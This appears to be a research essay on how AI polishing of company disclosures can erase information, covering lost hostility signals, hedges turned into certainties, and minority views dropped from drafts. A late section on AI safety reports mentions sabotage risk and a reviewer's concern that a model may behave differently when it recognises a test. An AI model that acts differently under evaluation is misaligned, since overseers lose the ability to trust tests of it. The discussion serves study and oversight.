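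Chen and Chen count the remaining 61 percent of the toxicity gap as collapse, which is probably an upper estimate. They retrained one kind of reader on at most 4,000 messages per signal, and a better reader with more examples might recover more. Still, because they retrained the reader, their test shows more than earlier work could. Sourati and colleagues found that programs for guessing authors' traits were about six percentage points less accurate on average on polished text, but they had trained the programs only on original text, so they could not tell how much of the loss retraining would recover.

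The problem gets worse when only some writers polish. In a simulation where half of the writers polished their text with Llama, a program searching for the most hostile tenth found 73 percent of those who had written unaided and 6 percent of those who had polished. Software that screens filings for signs of trouble could make a similar mistake if its developers trained it on human-written text. Troubled companies that polished their reports would look safer than equally troubled companies that did not.

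### From hostile comments to company reports

This experiment shows that polishing can destroy information, but its numbers do not carry over to disclosures. All four polishers were small open models, and they differed so much that a company's own assistant could do far more or far less damage than Llama. Most of the messages had no more than 80 words, while an annual report gives readers thousands of sentences in which to find a clue. (More text does not always help, however. In Malik and Awan's study, a program that pooled several original blog posts could identify every author, but with rewritten posts it never got much beyond half.)

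The main signal that Llama removed was hostility, which executives rarely express toward shareholders in a 10-K. Positive or negative sentiment is closer to what finance researchers mean by tone, and all four models kept 99 or 100 percent of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test had only three categories, so a model could score well even if it made a disastrous year sound merely bad.

The human ratings also measure how hostile a message sounded to other people, not necessarily how the writer felt. A company report can likewise sound calm or worried for reasons unrelated to the company's condition.

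There is evidence that small features of style vary with a company's condition. In *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often executives used the passive voice in their answers on 105,642 earnings calls. When earnings had fallen short of forecasts, more passive answers did not affect the share price that day but predicted lower returns over the next 61 trading days, so investors had apparently missed a warning.

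Among companies whose earnings beat forecasts by the most, shares rose an average of 4.38 percent if the executives were in the fifth who used the passive voice least, and 2.74 percent if they were in the fifth who used it most. That difference disappeared over the following quarter, so investors seem to have read too much into the passive voice when the news was good.

An assistant that followed the usual advice to prefer the active voice would remove the passive voice from a script. However, Tao and colleagues studied spoken answers, where Irons found no increase in AI-like text. The passive voice may not have the same meaning in prepared remarks.

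In van Nuenen's experiment, all three models also reduced first-person pronouns and words that express causes, features that Li linked to struggling companies or short-lived profits. Analysts could still rank companies by these words if polishing removed the same proportion from every report. They would lose information if polishing removed a larger proportion from the reports that had the most, as Llama did with hostile comments.

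### A test for management tone

An equivalent test on disclosures would need human-written documents, a measure of each company's condition that does not come from the text, and readers trained on both the original and the polished versions. Earnings call scripts from before ChatGPT would be suitable documents, with the next year's earnings as the measure.

Matera has already built much of what such a test requires. He took the executives' presentations from 35,203 calls and had a language model change their tone or emphasis while keeping the figures the same. He then fed the altered versions to programs he had trained to predict analysts' forecasts and later earnings. Making a presentation more optimistic raised the predicted forecasts by 0.35% of the share price and the predicted earnings by 0.26% of it. So tone carried information about future earnings, although analysts gave optimism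 too much weight. Researchers could turn this into a test of polishing by asking the model to improve the script instead of telling it to change the tone.

They would also have to allow for the figures, which predict much of next year's earnings and should survive polishing. Suppose a reader's predictions have a rank correlation with later earnings of 0.50 using the figures alone, 0.56 using the figures and the original script, and 0.53 using the figures and the polished script. Polishing has then halved the wording's contribution, from 0.06 to 0.03. Chen and Chen's formula would still put retention at 95 percent (0.53 / 0.56), because it also counts what the figures contribute.

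Old scripts pose another problem, because a current model may have learned from its training data what later happened to the company. If it made the scripts of companies that later failed slightly gloomier, polishing would appear to preserve information that the model had added. Matera avoided a similar problem by processing the calls with a language model trained on financial text from before 2014. A polishing test could remove names, dates and other identifying details from the scripts. Alternatively, it could use calls from after the model's training data ends, at companies that can show they wrote their scripts without AI.

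Finally, the test should include human editors. Lawyers and investor relations staff had usually reviewed a 2015 script before anyone read it aloud, so some of the executives' original tone had probably already been lost. With access to early internal drafts, researchers could have a model and an experienced editor each polish the same text, then compare how much each version reveals about the following year's earnings.

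## Do AI assistants remove hedges that carried information?

An edit can keep every figure in a disclosure, and its general tone, while changing how certain the claims sound. If an assistant turns "the repair may be complete by June" into "the repair will be complete by June", the date is the same but the company has promised more. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this change certainty distortion when the rewrite was meant to preserve the claim's meaning.

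Irons found that AI-like text in earnings calls expressed less uncertainty, but there is little other direct evidence from companies. The experiments that compare a text before and after rewriting use scientific and medical writing, where writers also choose their hedges carefully. Belem and colleagues list finance and law among the fields that still need testing.

### Measuring a change in certainty

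Suppose c(x) is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change between an original x₀ and a model's rewrite x₁ is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀),

which is positive if the rewrite sounds more certain and negative if it sounds less certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

Belem and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without being told which was the original. They used comparisons because older programs that scored each text separately gave nearly everything a high score. The model chose from five answers, ranging from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain, with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if it picked a different text as more certain each time. The rate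 counts slight changes as well as large ones.

To check the judge, 129 people assessed a sample drawn from 240 pairs of texts. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's, so the judge was at least as good a guide to that average as another person would have been. But if people can't agree on which of two sentences sounds more certain, some of the distortions the judge counted would make no difference to many readers. The overall rates are more reliable than the verdict on any single sentence.

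### How often rewriting changes certainty

The researchers used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, choosing half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge or a similar expression. Five models paraphrased both kinds of text, rewrote the findings as news for the *New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
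|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

*Share of rewrites that changed how certain the text sounded, from Belem and colleagues.*

Most of the models raised certainty between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were exceptions, raising and lowering it about equally often on scientific findings. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

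Some of the distortion in the news versions probably comes from journalistic conventions. Claude and Gemini tended to write that "researchers have discovered" something the original only suggested. But human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9 percent of cases. The comparison is loose, because a journalist may have interviewed the scientists and had good reason to state a finding with more or less certainty than the paper.

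Whole documents gave lower rates. When the models worked on 500 academic abstracts, between 15 and 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For complete X-ray findings, only 2 to 5 percent changed. The researchers have not checked this part of their method against human judgements. Annual reports are also whole documents, but the rates in these two fields are too far apart to tell which one annual reports would resemble.

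Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found larger losses when models had more rewriting to do. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 medical conditions or findings, along with the phrase that showed how certain each one was. They sorted the phrases into five levels: definitely absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), undetermined ("unclear"), and something to check ("rule out"). Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients.

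When the condition still appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level of certainty in 34 to 46 percent of cases. In another 38 to 45 percent, they dropped the phrase and stated the condition as definite. They made the claim less certain in about 1 or 2 percent. These figures overstate the loss of hedges, because more than a third of the marked items were plain negations such as "no pneumonia". The models also left out 45 to 67 percent of the conditions. A summary has to omit something, but leaving out "possible pneumonia" tells the reader even less than changing it to "pneumonia".

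The models' main problem was keeping hedges when asked for a readable summary, rather than understanding them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78 percent of the time, though it did worst on "possible".

### Why uneven changes lose information

Readers can learn to correct for an assistant that makes every claim one step firmer, but not for one that makes hedged and firm claims sound alike. Belem and colleagues' results suggest that models do the latter to some extent. For scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain sentences and lowered the certainty of 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. For X-ray sentences, the figures were 25 to 30 percent and less than 16 percent, respectively. Some convergence is unavoidable, since a sentence that is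 already certain has little room to become more so, but readers who rely on the difference between hedged and firm sentences lose information whatever the cause.

The earlier example of the unfinished plant shows how much information could be lost. In that example, companies in serious trouble hedged about the opening date 80 percent of the time, and other companies did so 20 percent of the time. Suppose an assistant removes the hedge from 30 percent of the hedged drafts and adds one to 10 percent of the unhedged drafts, which is similar to the X-ray results. Companies in serious trouble would then hedge 58 percent of the time, and other companies 22 percent.

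Drafts with a hedge now have a 53 percent chance of trouble, down from 63 percent, and drafts without one have a 19 percent chance, up from 10 percent. The information in the hedge falls from 0.24 bits to 0.09, a loss of nearly two thirds. But the number of drafts with a hedge falls only from 38 in 100 to 33, so an auditor who only counted hedges might think little had changed.

For the same reason, better prompts are only a partial remedy. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news versions. The instruction about certainty also roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but that does not restore the original differences between claims. About 40 percent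 of the rewrites still sounded either more or less certain than they should have, and a reader can't tell which ones. In Du and colleagues' study, a prompt to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share of correct certainty levels to at most 63 percent.

### Repeated edits and stronger models

Several people may polish the same paragraph before a company publishes it, so the effect of repeated rewriting also matters. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings appeared in the first rewrite, but the distortion of X-ray sentences kept growing in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of those sentences sound more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

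The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so there were more for the later rewrites to remove. Risk factors are also full of "may" and "could", so rewriting might remove hedges from them too, but no one has run the test on them.

The models tested were mostly small and cheap. Larger models were then tested on the two tasks with the most distortion, and did only somewhat better.

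| Smaller and larger model | Task | Any change, smaller model | Any change, larger model | More certain, smaller model | More certain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | Scientific finding, as news | 44.3% | 46.1% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | 25.8% | 19.0% | 20.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Scientific finding, as news | 74.8% | 55.7% | 49.6% | 31.7% |
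| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | 29.1% | 27.4% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Scientific finding, as news | 75.3% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | 24.3% | 18.6% | 14.8% | 15.5% |

*Share of all rewrites, from Belem and colleagues.*

In its news versions, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of 31 percent of the findings and raised that of only 15 percent, so larger models do not always err towards confidence. Newer models might do better, but the larger models' results give no reason to assume that greater scale solves the problem.

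A related experiment gives another reason for caution about GPT-5.4. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument expressing a given view on a proposition, such as "we should increase fuel tax", and had a second copy of the model identify the view from the argument. Across 112 propositions, the second copy correctly identified "agree strongly" 99.6 percent of the time, but plain "agree" only 14.7 percent of the time and plain "disagree" 13.6 percent. It often mistook moderate views for strong ones.

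Strength of opinion differs from certainty, and the second copy may have misread some of the arguments. But a manager who asks for a paragraph expressing moderate concern about a project could have the same difficulty. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and allowing it more reasoning raised its average accuracy across all five views from 59 to 77.5 percent.

### Hedges in real documents

Hedging has also declined in some published research since ChatGPT appeared. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" remained almost as common. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports that hedging began to fall around 2024, mainly in abstracts with signs of AI writing.

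According to *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), hedging fell in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but rose in those on the medical preprint server medRxiv. All three studies count words without measuring how strong the underlying results were. If machine-learning researchers had more conclusive results, using fewer hedges would be accurate.

Clinical notes allow a more direct comparison because researchers can see what the person responsible for the text changed. At University of California clinics, commercial AI tools listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the clinician edits before signing. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of these notes before and after editing, looking mainly at passages that clinicians had reworded. In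 4,803 sections, clinicians added at least one hedge to passages where the AI had used none. In 3,135, they removed every hedge the AI had used in those passages.

The most common swap between hedging terms was from "likely" to "possibly", which occurred 71 times. Hedging edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. This suggests that the drafts were often too certain for the people who had to sign them.

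The study doesn't prove that AI assistants remove informative hedges, partly because the clinicians' replacement passages were on average 43 percent longer than the AI's. They contained 49 percent more hedges, but by a rough calculation from the study's averages, the density of hedges rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. Most of the additional hedges could therefore have come with additional content. The study's list of 536 hedging terms also included "if" and "or", which often don't express doubt.

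The study did not compare the AI's drafts with drafts by human assistants, to which clinicians might have added just as many hedges. The AI also worked from a conversation rather than a clinician's own draft, so a hedge missing from its text may never have been spoken. Clinicians may also add hedges for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In earlier interviews cited by Zhou and colleagues, some clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection.

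### When "could" describes the past

Companies have the same motive, so a hedge in a risk factor may reveal little about what the company knows. In some cases, such a hedge has concealed an event that had already happened.

Shareholders who later sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, alleged that Google discovered in 2018 that a software fault had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet warned in its risk factors that security and privacy failures could harm the business, and said in its next two quarterly reports that these risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed, reasoning that a warning that something could happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened.

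The same court took a similar view of Facebook in 2023. The company's annual report for 2016 had warned that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation and business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that risk factors are about the future, so a reasonable investor would not read them as statements about the past. The Supreme Court heard its appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without settling the question. Both appeal rulings were about whether the shareholders could continue their lawsuits, and neither established that the company had misled anyone.

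In October 2024 the SEC brought cases against four technology companies affected by the attack on the software maker SolarWinds. The companies agreed to pay between $990,000 and $4 million each without admitting or denying the allegations. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), the disputed wording included risk factors in which Unisys told investors that cyberattacks "could" result in the loss of information and described what might follow "if our systems are accessed". Those risk factors had hardly changed since before Unisys learned of the breach.

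Check Point disclosed in its risk factors that it encountered intrusions "from time to time" and that none had caused material harm. The SEC objected because the text was virtually the same before and after an attack in which the intruder spent months in the company's network. In both cases, the wording stayed the same when the company's situation changed, so readers could not have learned about the change from it.

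Avaya's disclosure expressed too little uncertainty. The company reported that an intruder had accessed a "limited number" of email messages. The SEC alleged that Avaya omitted the material fact that it could examine only 44 of the 145 files the intruder had compromised, and so could not determine whether the rest contained sensitive information. Investors would have learned more from an admission that the company did not know than from the reassuring phrase.

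The law is still disputed. The SEC said in its announcement, as quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024), that the ban on half-truths has "no exception for statements in risk-factor disclosures". Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that many of the omitted details would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. A few months earlier, a federal judge had dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds itself.

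If every company writes that a breach "could" occur, readers who know this learn nothing from the word, as with the "may" added to every draft in the earlier example. But a reader who takes "could" to mean "has not yet" will think there is almost no chance that a breach has already happened, and would have been better off without the sentence.

### Evidential and protective hedges

An evidential hedge depends on how strong the writer's evidence is, as when engineers drop "we believe" from a forecast once the last pump passes inspection. A lawyer who would keep "could" in the risk factors whatever the investigation found is using a protective hedge, which is meant to limit liability.

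The same word can inform readers, protect the organisation, or do both, so the sentence alone may not show why it was used. Previous years' reports help, because a hedge that stays the same however the business changes is probably protective. Internal drafts and investigation records would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

Suppose a company discovers an intruder in its network in March. It knows the intruder opened 1,200 customer records, but not whether the intruder copied them. Its draft risk factor reads: "In March we found an intruder in our network who may have copied customer records, and such attacks could harm our business." Here "may" is evidential, because the investigation is still open, while "could" is protective, because any company could write the same about its business. An editor might change the sentence in four ways.

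| Edit | New sentence | Hedges (originally 2) | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidential hedge | "In March we found an intruder in our network who copied customer records, and such attacks could harm our business." | 1 | Lost: readers can't tell that the copying is unconfirmed |
| Remove the protective hedge and its clause | "In March we found an intruder in our network who may have copied customer records." | 1 | Almost none lost: readers already knew that attacks do harm |
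| Make the event hypothetical | "Intruders could enter our network and copy customer records, which could harm our business." | 2 | Most lost: the intrusion and its date have disappeared |
| Add a fact | "In March we found an intruder in our network who opened 1,200 customer records and may have copied them." | 1 | Added: readers learn how many customers the intrusion may affect |

The number of hedges is a poor guide to how much information a new sentence loses or adds. Three of the new sentences contain one hedge each, but one loses information, one loses almost none and one adds some. The worst of the four has as many hedges as the original. An assistant could write any of the first three from the draft alone, but it would need the investigation's records, or help from someone who had read them, to write the fourth.

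Deleting protective hedges would not have improved Unisys's risk factors much either. Without "could", a sentence about cyberattacks becomes a firmer statement about cyberattacks in general, and readers still don't learn that one has taken place. An assistant asked to reword last year's text could make matters worse, because investors who compare reports might assume from the new wording that someone had reviewed the risk.

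An auditor could use a certainty score like Belem and colleagues' to find sentences whose certainty has changed, but would have to check the evidence to judge whether each change was justified. Using a second model to approve the edits is less dependable. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted changes such as "roughly" to "exactly" in 80 passages, and four AI judges wrongly approved them 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also been reworded. Such a checker is therefore more likely to miss a deleted "may" in a heavily reworded report than in one where little else has changed.

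## Can AI drafting hide disagreement inside an organisation?

A hedge is sometimes the only sign left of a disagreement inside an organisation. If two departments are sure that a plant will open in September and a third doubts it, they may settle on "should open". An assistant that changes this to "will open" removes that sign. Even if it keeps "should", readers don't learn who doubted the date, or why.

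No study appears to have tested whether AI drafting removes disagreement from real disclosures. The available evidence comes from public bodies that have recorded or concealed disagreement among their own experts, and from experiments in which models summarised people's opinions.

### Three estimates, one average

Suppose a company is building ten plants, all with the type of pump that failed inspection in Rotterdam. It asks three departments how likely each plant is to open late. Engineering says 70 percent, while procurement and finance each say 10 percent, so the average is 30 percent. At a second company with the same project, all three departments say 30 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

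Both companies could truthfully report an average estimate of 30 percent, or three late plants out of ten. But suppose their lenders can demand early repayment if six or more plants are late. The second company has about a 5 percent chance of having that many late plants, if the estimate is right and the delays are independent of one another.

At the first company, a reader might assume that one department is right without knowing which. There is then one chance in three that engineering is right, in which case six or more plants will be late with a probability of 85 percent. If procurement and finance are right, the probability is only about 0.01 percent. The overall chance is

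1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 0.0001 = 0.28,

or 28 percent, about six times as high as at the second company. How much of this a reader can work out depends on the wording of the report.

| Wording in the first company's report | What a reader can conclude about six or more late plants |
|---|---|
| "Engineering estimates a 70 percent chance of delay at each plant, and procurement and finance estimate 10 percent" | 28 percent, or more if the reader trusts engineering most |
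| "Our three departments' estimates range from 10 to 70 percent" | Between 28 and 57 percent, depending on the third estimate |
| "We estimate a 30 percent chance of delay at each plant" | 5 percent, if the reader assumes that the departments agree |
| "Most departments consider delays unlikely" | Very little, because the dissenting estimate is missing |
| "Some plants may open later than planned" | Almost nothing |

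Votes work in a similar way. A committee of twelve makes the same decision whether it votes 12–0 or 7–5, but seven members would have to change their minds to reverse the 12–0 vote, and only two to reverse the 7–5 vote.

Engineering's dissent tells readers nothing, however, if it predicts a 70 percent chance of delay on every project.

### How the Federal Reserve reports its divisions

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has established conventions for reporting disagreement. It issues a short statement after each meeting and detailed minutes three weeks later. *The FOMC meeting minutes* (Meade, Burk and Josselyn, 2015) quotes Ben Bernanke, then the chairman, telling colleagues in 2006 that the statement was closer to a consensus, while the minutes tried to express "the range of views". A year earlier, two regional Federal Reserve presidents had complained that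 the statement did not reflect how uncertain participants were.

The minutes list votes by name and use graded terms for everything else. From largest to smallest, these are "all", "all but one", "almost all", "most", "many", "several", "few", "a couple" or "two", and "one". The terms also cover the regional presidents who join the discussion but have no vote that year.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for July 2026 records a 9–3 vote to keep the target range for interest rates at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan voted against, preferring a quarter-point rise. "Most" participants supported the decision, "several" favoured a rise, and "many" thought one would probably be necessary if inflation did not fall. Continuum Economics' analyst note *FOMC Minutes* took "several" to mean that more than three people had wanted a rise,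 presumably including regional presidents without a vote.

By late October the range was a quarter of a point higher. The committee then left it unchanged, with Hammack and Lisa Cook dissenting in favour of another rise, according to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, reports that the minutes described the decision as "a close call", so the two dissents do not necessarily mean that the committee was less divided than in July.

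Meade and colleagues found that statements of consensus or near-consensus fell from nearly 60 percent of the graded terms in participants' paragraphs in 2005 to about 25 percent in 2014. A word count cannot show whether opinions had diverged or the staff had begun to report them more fully.

Careless polishing could easily make this vocabulary less precise. A writer who wants to avoid repeating "several" might use "some", "a number of" or "various", none of which has a place in the official order. Federal Reserve staff already use these words occasionally, but an assistant that replaced graded terms for variety would make the minutes read better and leave readers knowing less about how many people held each view.

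### Do investors use dissent?

Before March 2002, the public did not learn how committee members had voted until weeks after the meeting. Since then, the statement has included the votes. Madeira and Madeira (2019), in *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets*, used this change to test whether investors respond to dissent. They measured the S&P 500 share index from 10 minutes before each announcement to 20 minutes after.

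Of the 59 announcements with a dissent between March 2002 and January 2018, 37 (62.7 percent) coincided with a fall in the index, compared with 28 of the 72 unanimous ones (38.9 percent) in the same period. The pattern did not appear in the earlier period, when investors could not yet see the votes. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for unexpected changes in interest rates, and the wording of the statements did not seem to explain it.

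This is good evidence that investors use dissent when they can see it, but it is less clear what they learn from it. Most dissenters wanted higher interest rates. If investors had simply concluded that rates would rise, government bond prices should have reacted too, but the researchers found no difference there. Share prices also seemed to react less when the dissenters had often dissented before, as expected if habitual objections carry less information. But that result disappeared in daily data.

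Madeira and Madeira suggest that committee members may be reluctant to dissent partly because markets react badly. A company has a similar reason to appear united if revealing a split among its engineers might make its shares fall.

Formal dissents also understate disagreement. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2023), Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues read the transcripts of 268 committee meetings between 1966 and 1990 and recorded which policy each participant preferred. Even members who strongly disagreed with a decision rarely voted against it. Those who did vote against a decision had less influence over decisions at later meetings.

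The researchers excluded later meetings because the committee's 1993 decision to publish transcripts had made participants less willing to dissent or express controversial views. Recording objections can therefore discourage people from raising them. Employees who know that a drafting tool saves their comments, and that a court might read them, may prefer to raise their doubts by phone.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

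In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, known as a National Intelligence Estimate. Its declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), attributes to "most agencies" the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It also contains a long dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau, which considered the evidence inadequate.

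Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's bureau thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets, citing the very large quantities, how the Iraqis had tested them, and how little they had done to keep the purchases secret. It also relied on technical experts at the Department of Energy, who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed with the majority that Iraq's nuclear programme was under way.

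Readers of the classified version could therefore see that technical experts doubted the main technical evidence, which might matter more than the number of agencies on each side. The CIA released the public version a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Mathews and Miller, 2004) compared the two and found that the public version did not mention the two departments' dissents or the air force's. Where agencies disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts believe". It also omitted a table of confidence levels and deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings.

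The phrase "most analysts" was accurate, and it resembles the graded terms the Federal Reserve uses, such as "most". But it turned a department's reasoned objection into the opinion of an unknown number of unnamed people. The Federal Reserve's minutes also give the dissenters' names and preferences, so readers lose much less information.

Some omissions, such as a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons, made the public version less alarming. Officials told Senate staff that they left out disputes between agencies because publishing an innocent explanation for the tubes could give Iraq a cover story. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee that investigated concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

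This dissent is so well known partly because the search for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion failed. People are less likely to remember dissents that turned out to be wrong. The case also did not involve AI, since human editors removed these dissents.

### How a draft could lose a minority view

An assistant could produce similar results in a company without anyone intending it. Suppose an engineer comments on a draft, "I don't think we can make September", and a finance manager replies that September is fine. Someone asks the assistant to incorporate all comments and make the text consistent. It writes, "We continue to target a September opening, subject to the usual project risks." Both comments influenced the sentence, but the board can't tell from it that the engineer expects the plant to open late. If the company deletes the comments from the file, even the drafters may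 forget that the engineer disagreed.

A minority point can also disappear because each person in the chain wants a shorter text. If the point has a 70 percent chance of surviving each summary, and the plant, the division and head office each write one, its chance of reaching the board is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and each summary might look reasonable to someone who compared it with the one before.

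An assistant can also easily merge conflicting estimates. Given the earlier repair estimates of two years and one year, it might write "about 18 months", a figure that neither department believes. The shift towards neutral essays among heavy AI users hints that models may encourage this kind of compromise, though each of those essays had only one author and so no one else's opinion to merge.

### Do models under-report minorities?

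*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives more direct evidence on summaries. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen models summarised the opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

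Every model represented the self-described minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs but only about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale the human raters used.

The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

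Fewer than one in ten of these opinions belonged to both minorities. People who thought they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest that this hesitancy made models more likely to overlook these views. If the same is true in companies, an engineer's tentative warning could be more likely to be overlooked than a confident one, even when its wording accurately reflects the evidence.

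The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. The study also did not compare the models with human summarisers. No short summary can cover 1,000 opinions equally well, so leaving out some rare ones may be reasonable, but this is harder to justify for a disclosure committee with ten contributors.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) shows that models can also take minority views into account. In the experiment, members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafted several possible group statements from the opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Members then critiqued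 these statements, and the system used the critiques to write revised versions for them to judge.

The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. An analysis of the texts' embeddings found that successful statements incorporated dissenters' critiques while still respecting the majority's view. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards.

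The critique stage is probably the most useful part for companies, because contributors could object before the text was final. An engineer whose comment goes into an AI-assisted annual report may never see how the final text used it. A company could copy this stage by sending each contributor the relevant paragraph before the disclosure committee meets.

But the system was designed to find statements that people could agree on, not to tell outsiders how much they disagreed. All three departments in the earlier example would endorse "we will open each plant as soon as it is ready", because it fits engineering's view and offends nobody. Lenders would learn nothing from it about the risk that six plants will open late.

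### Reviewers' objections in AI safety reports

Some AI developers deal with this problem by publishing objections to their safety reports separately. Anthropic (2025) released a pilot report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. The company published two reviews with it, one by an internal team that stress-tests its safety work and one by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) summarises the report as concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible.

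In a post introducing the report, Anthropic said that its authors largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. More time and discussion might have resolved some disagreements, but the company preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. Like the Federal Reserve's minutes, this gives readers a conclusion and some idea of how contested it was.

A separate review with its own author also prevents anyone polishing the main report, whether a person or a model, from toning down the reviewer's objections. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and included a section on areas of disagreement. METR's main objection was that Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment might not be sensitive enough, partly because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR also criticised the strength of the reasoning in several places.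 A single document that both organisations had to approve might have reduced these objections to a remark that the tests have limitations.

The reviewers also see evidence that the public does not. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) received a draft of the internal review and a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's disagreement is therefore more valuable to outsiders, who can't check those passages themselves. But it does not reveal disagreements among the people who wrote the report, which could still disappear during drafting.

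Neither Anthropic nor any other developer appears to have said publicly that a model helped draft one of these safety reports. Researchers therefore can't compare AI-drafted reports with human-written ones to see which preserve more disagreement.

Reviewers can also preserve objections that a later draft resolves. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger of models automating AI research. The original responded to the report as it stood, and the update accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Both versions include an appendix explaining how they differ, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed, which they could not learn from the final report alone.

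## What pushes AI drafts towards flattering or uniform text, and what pushes back?

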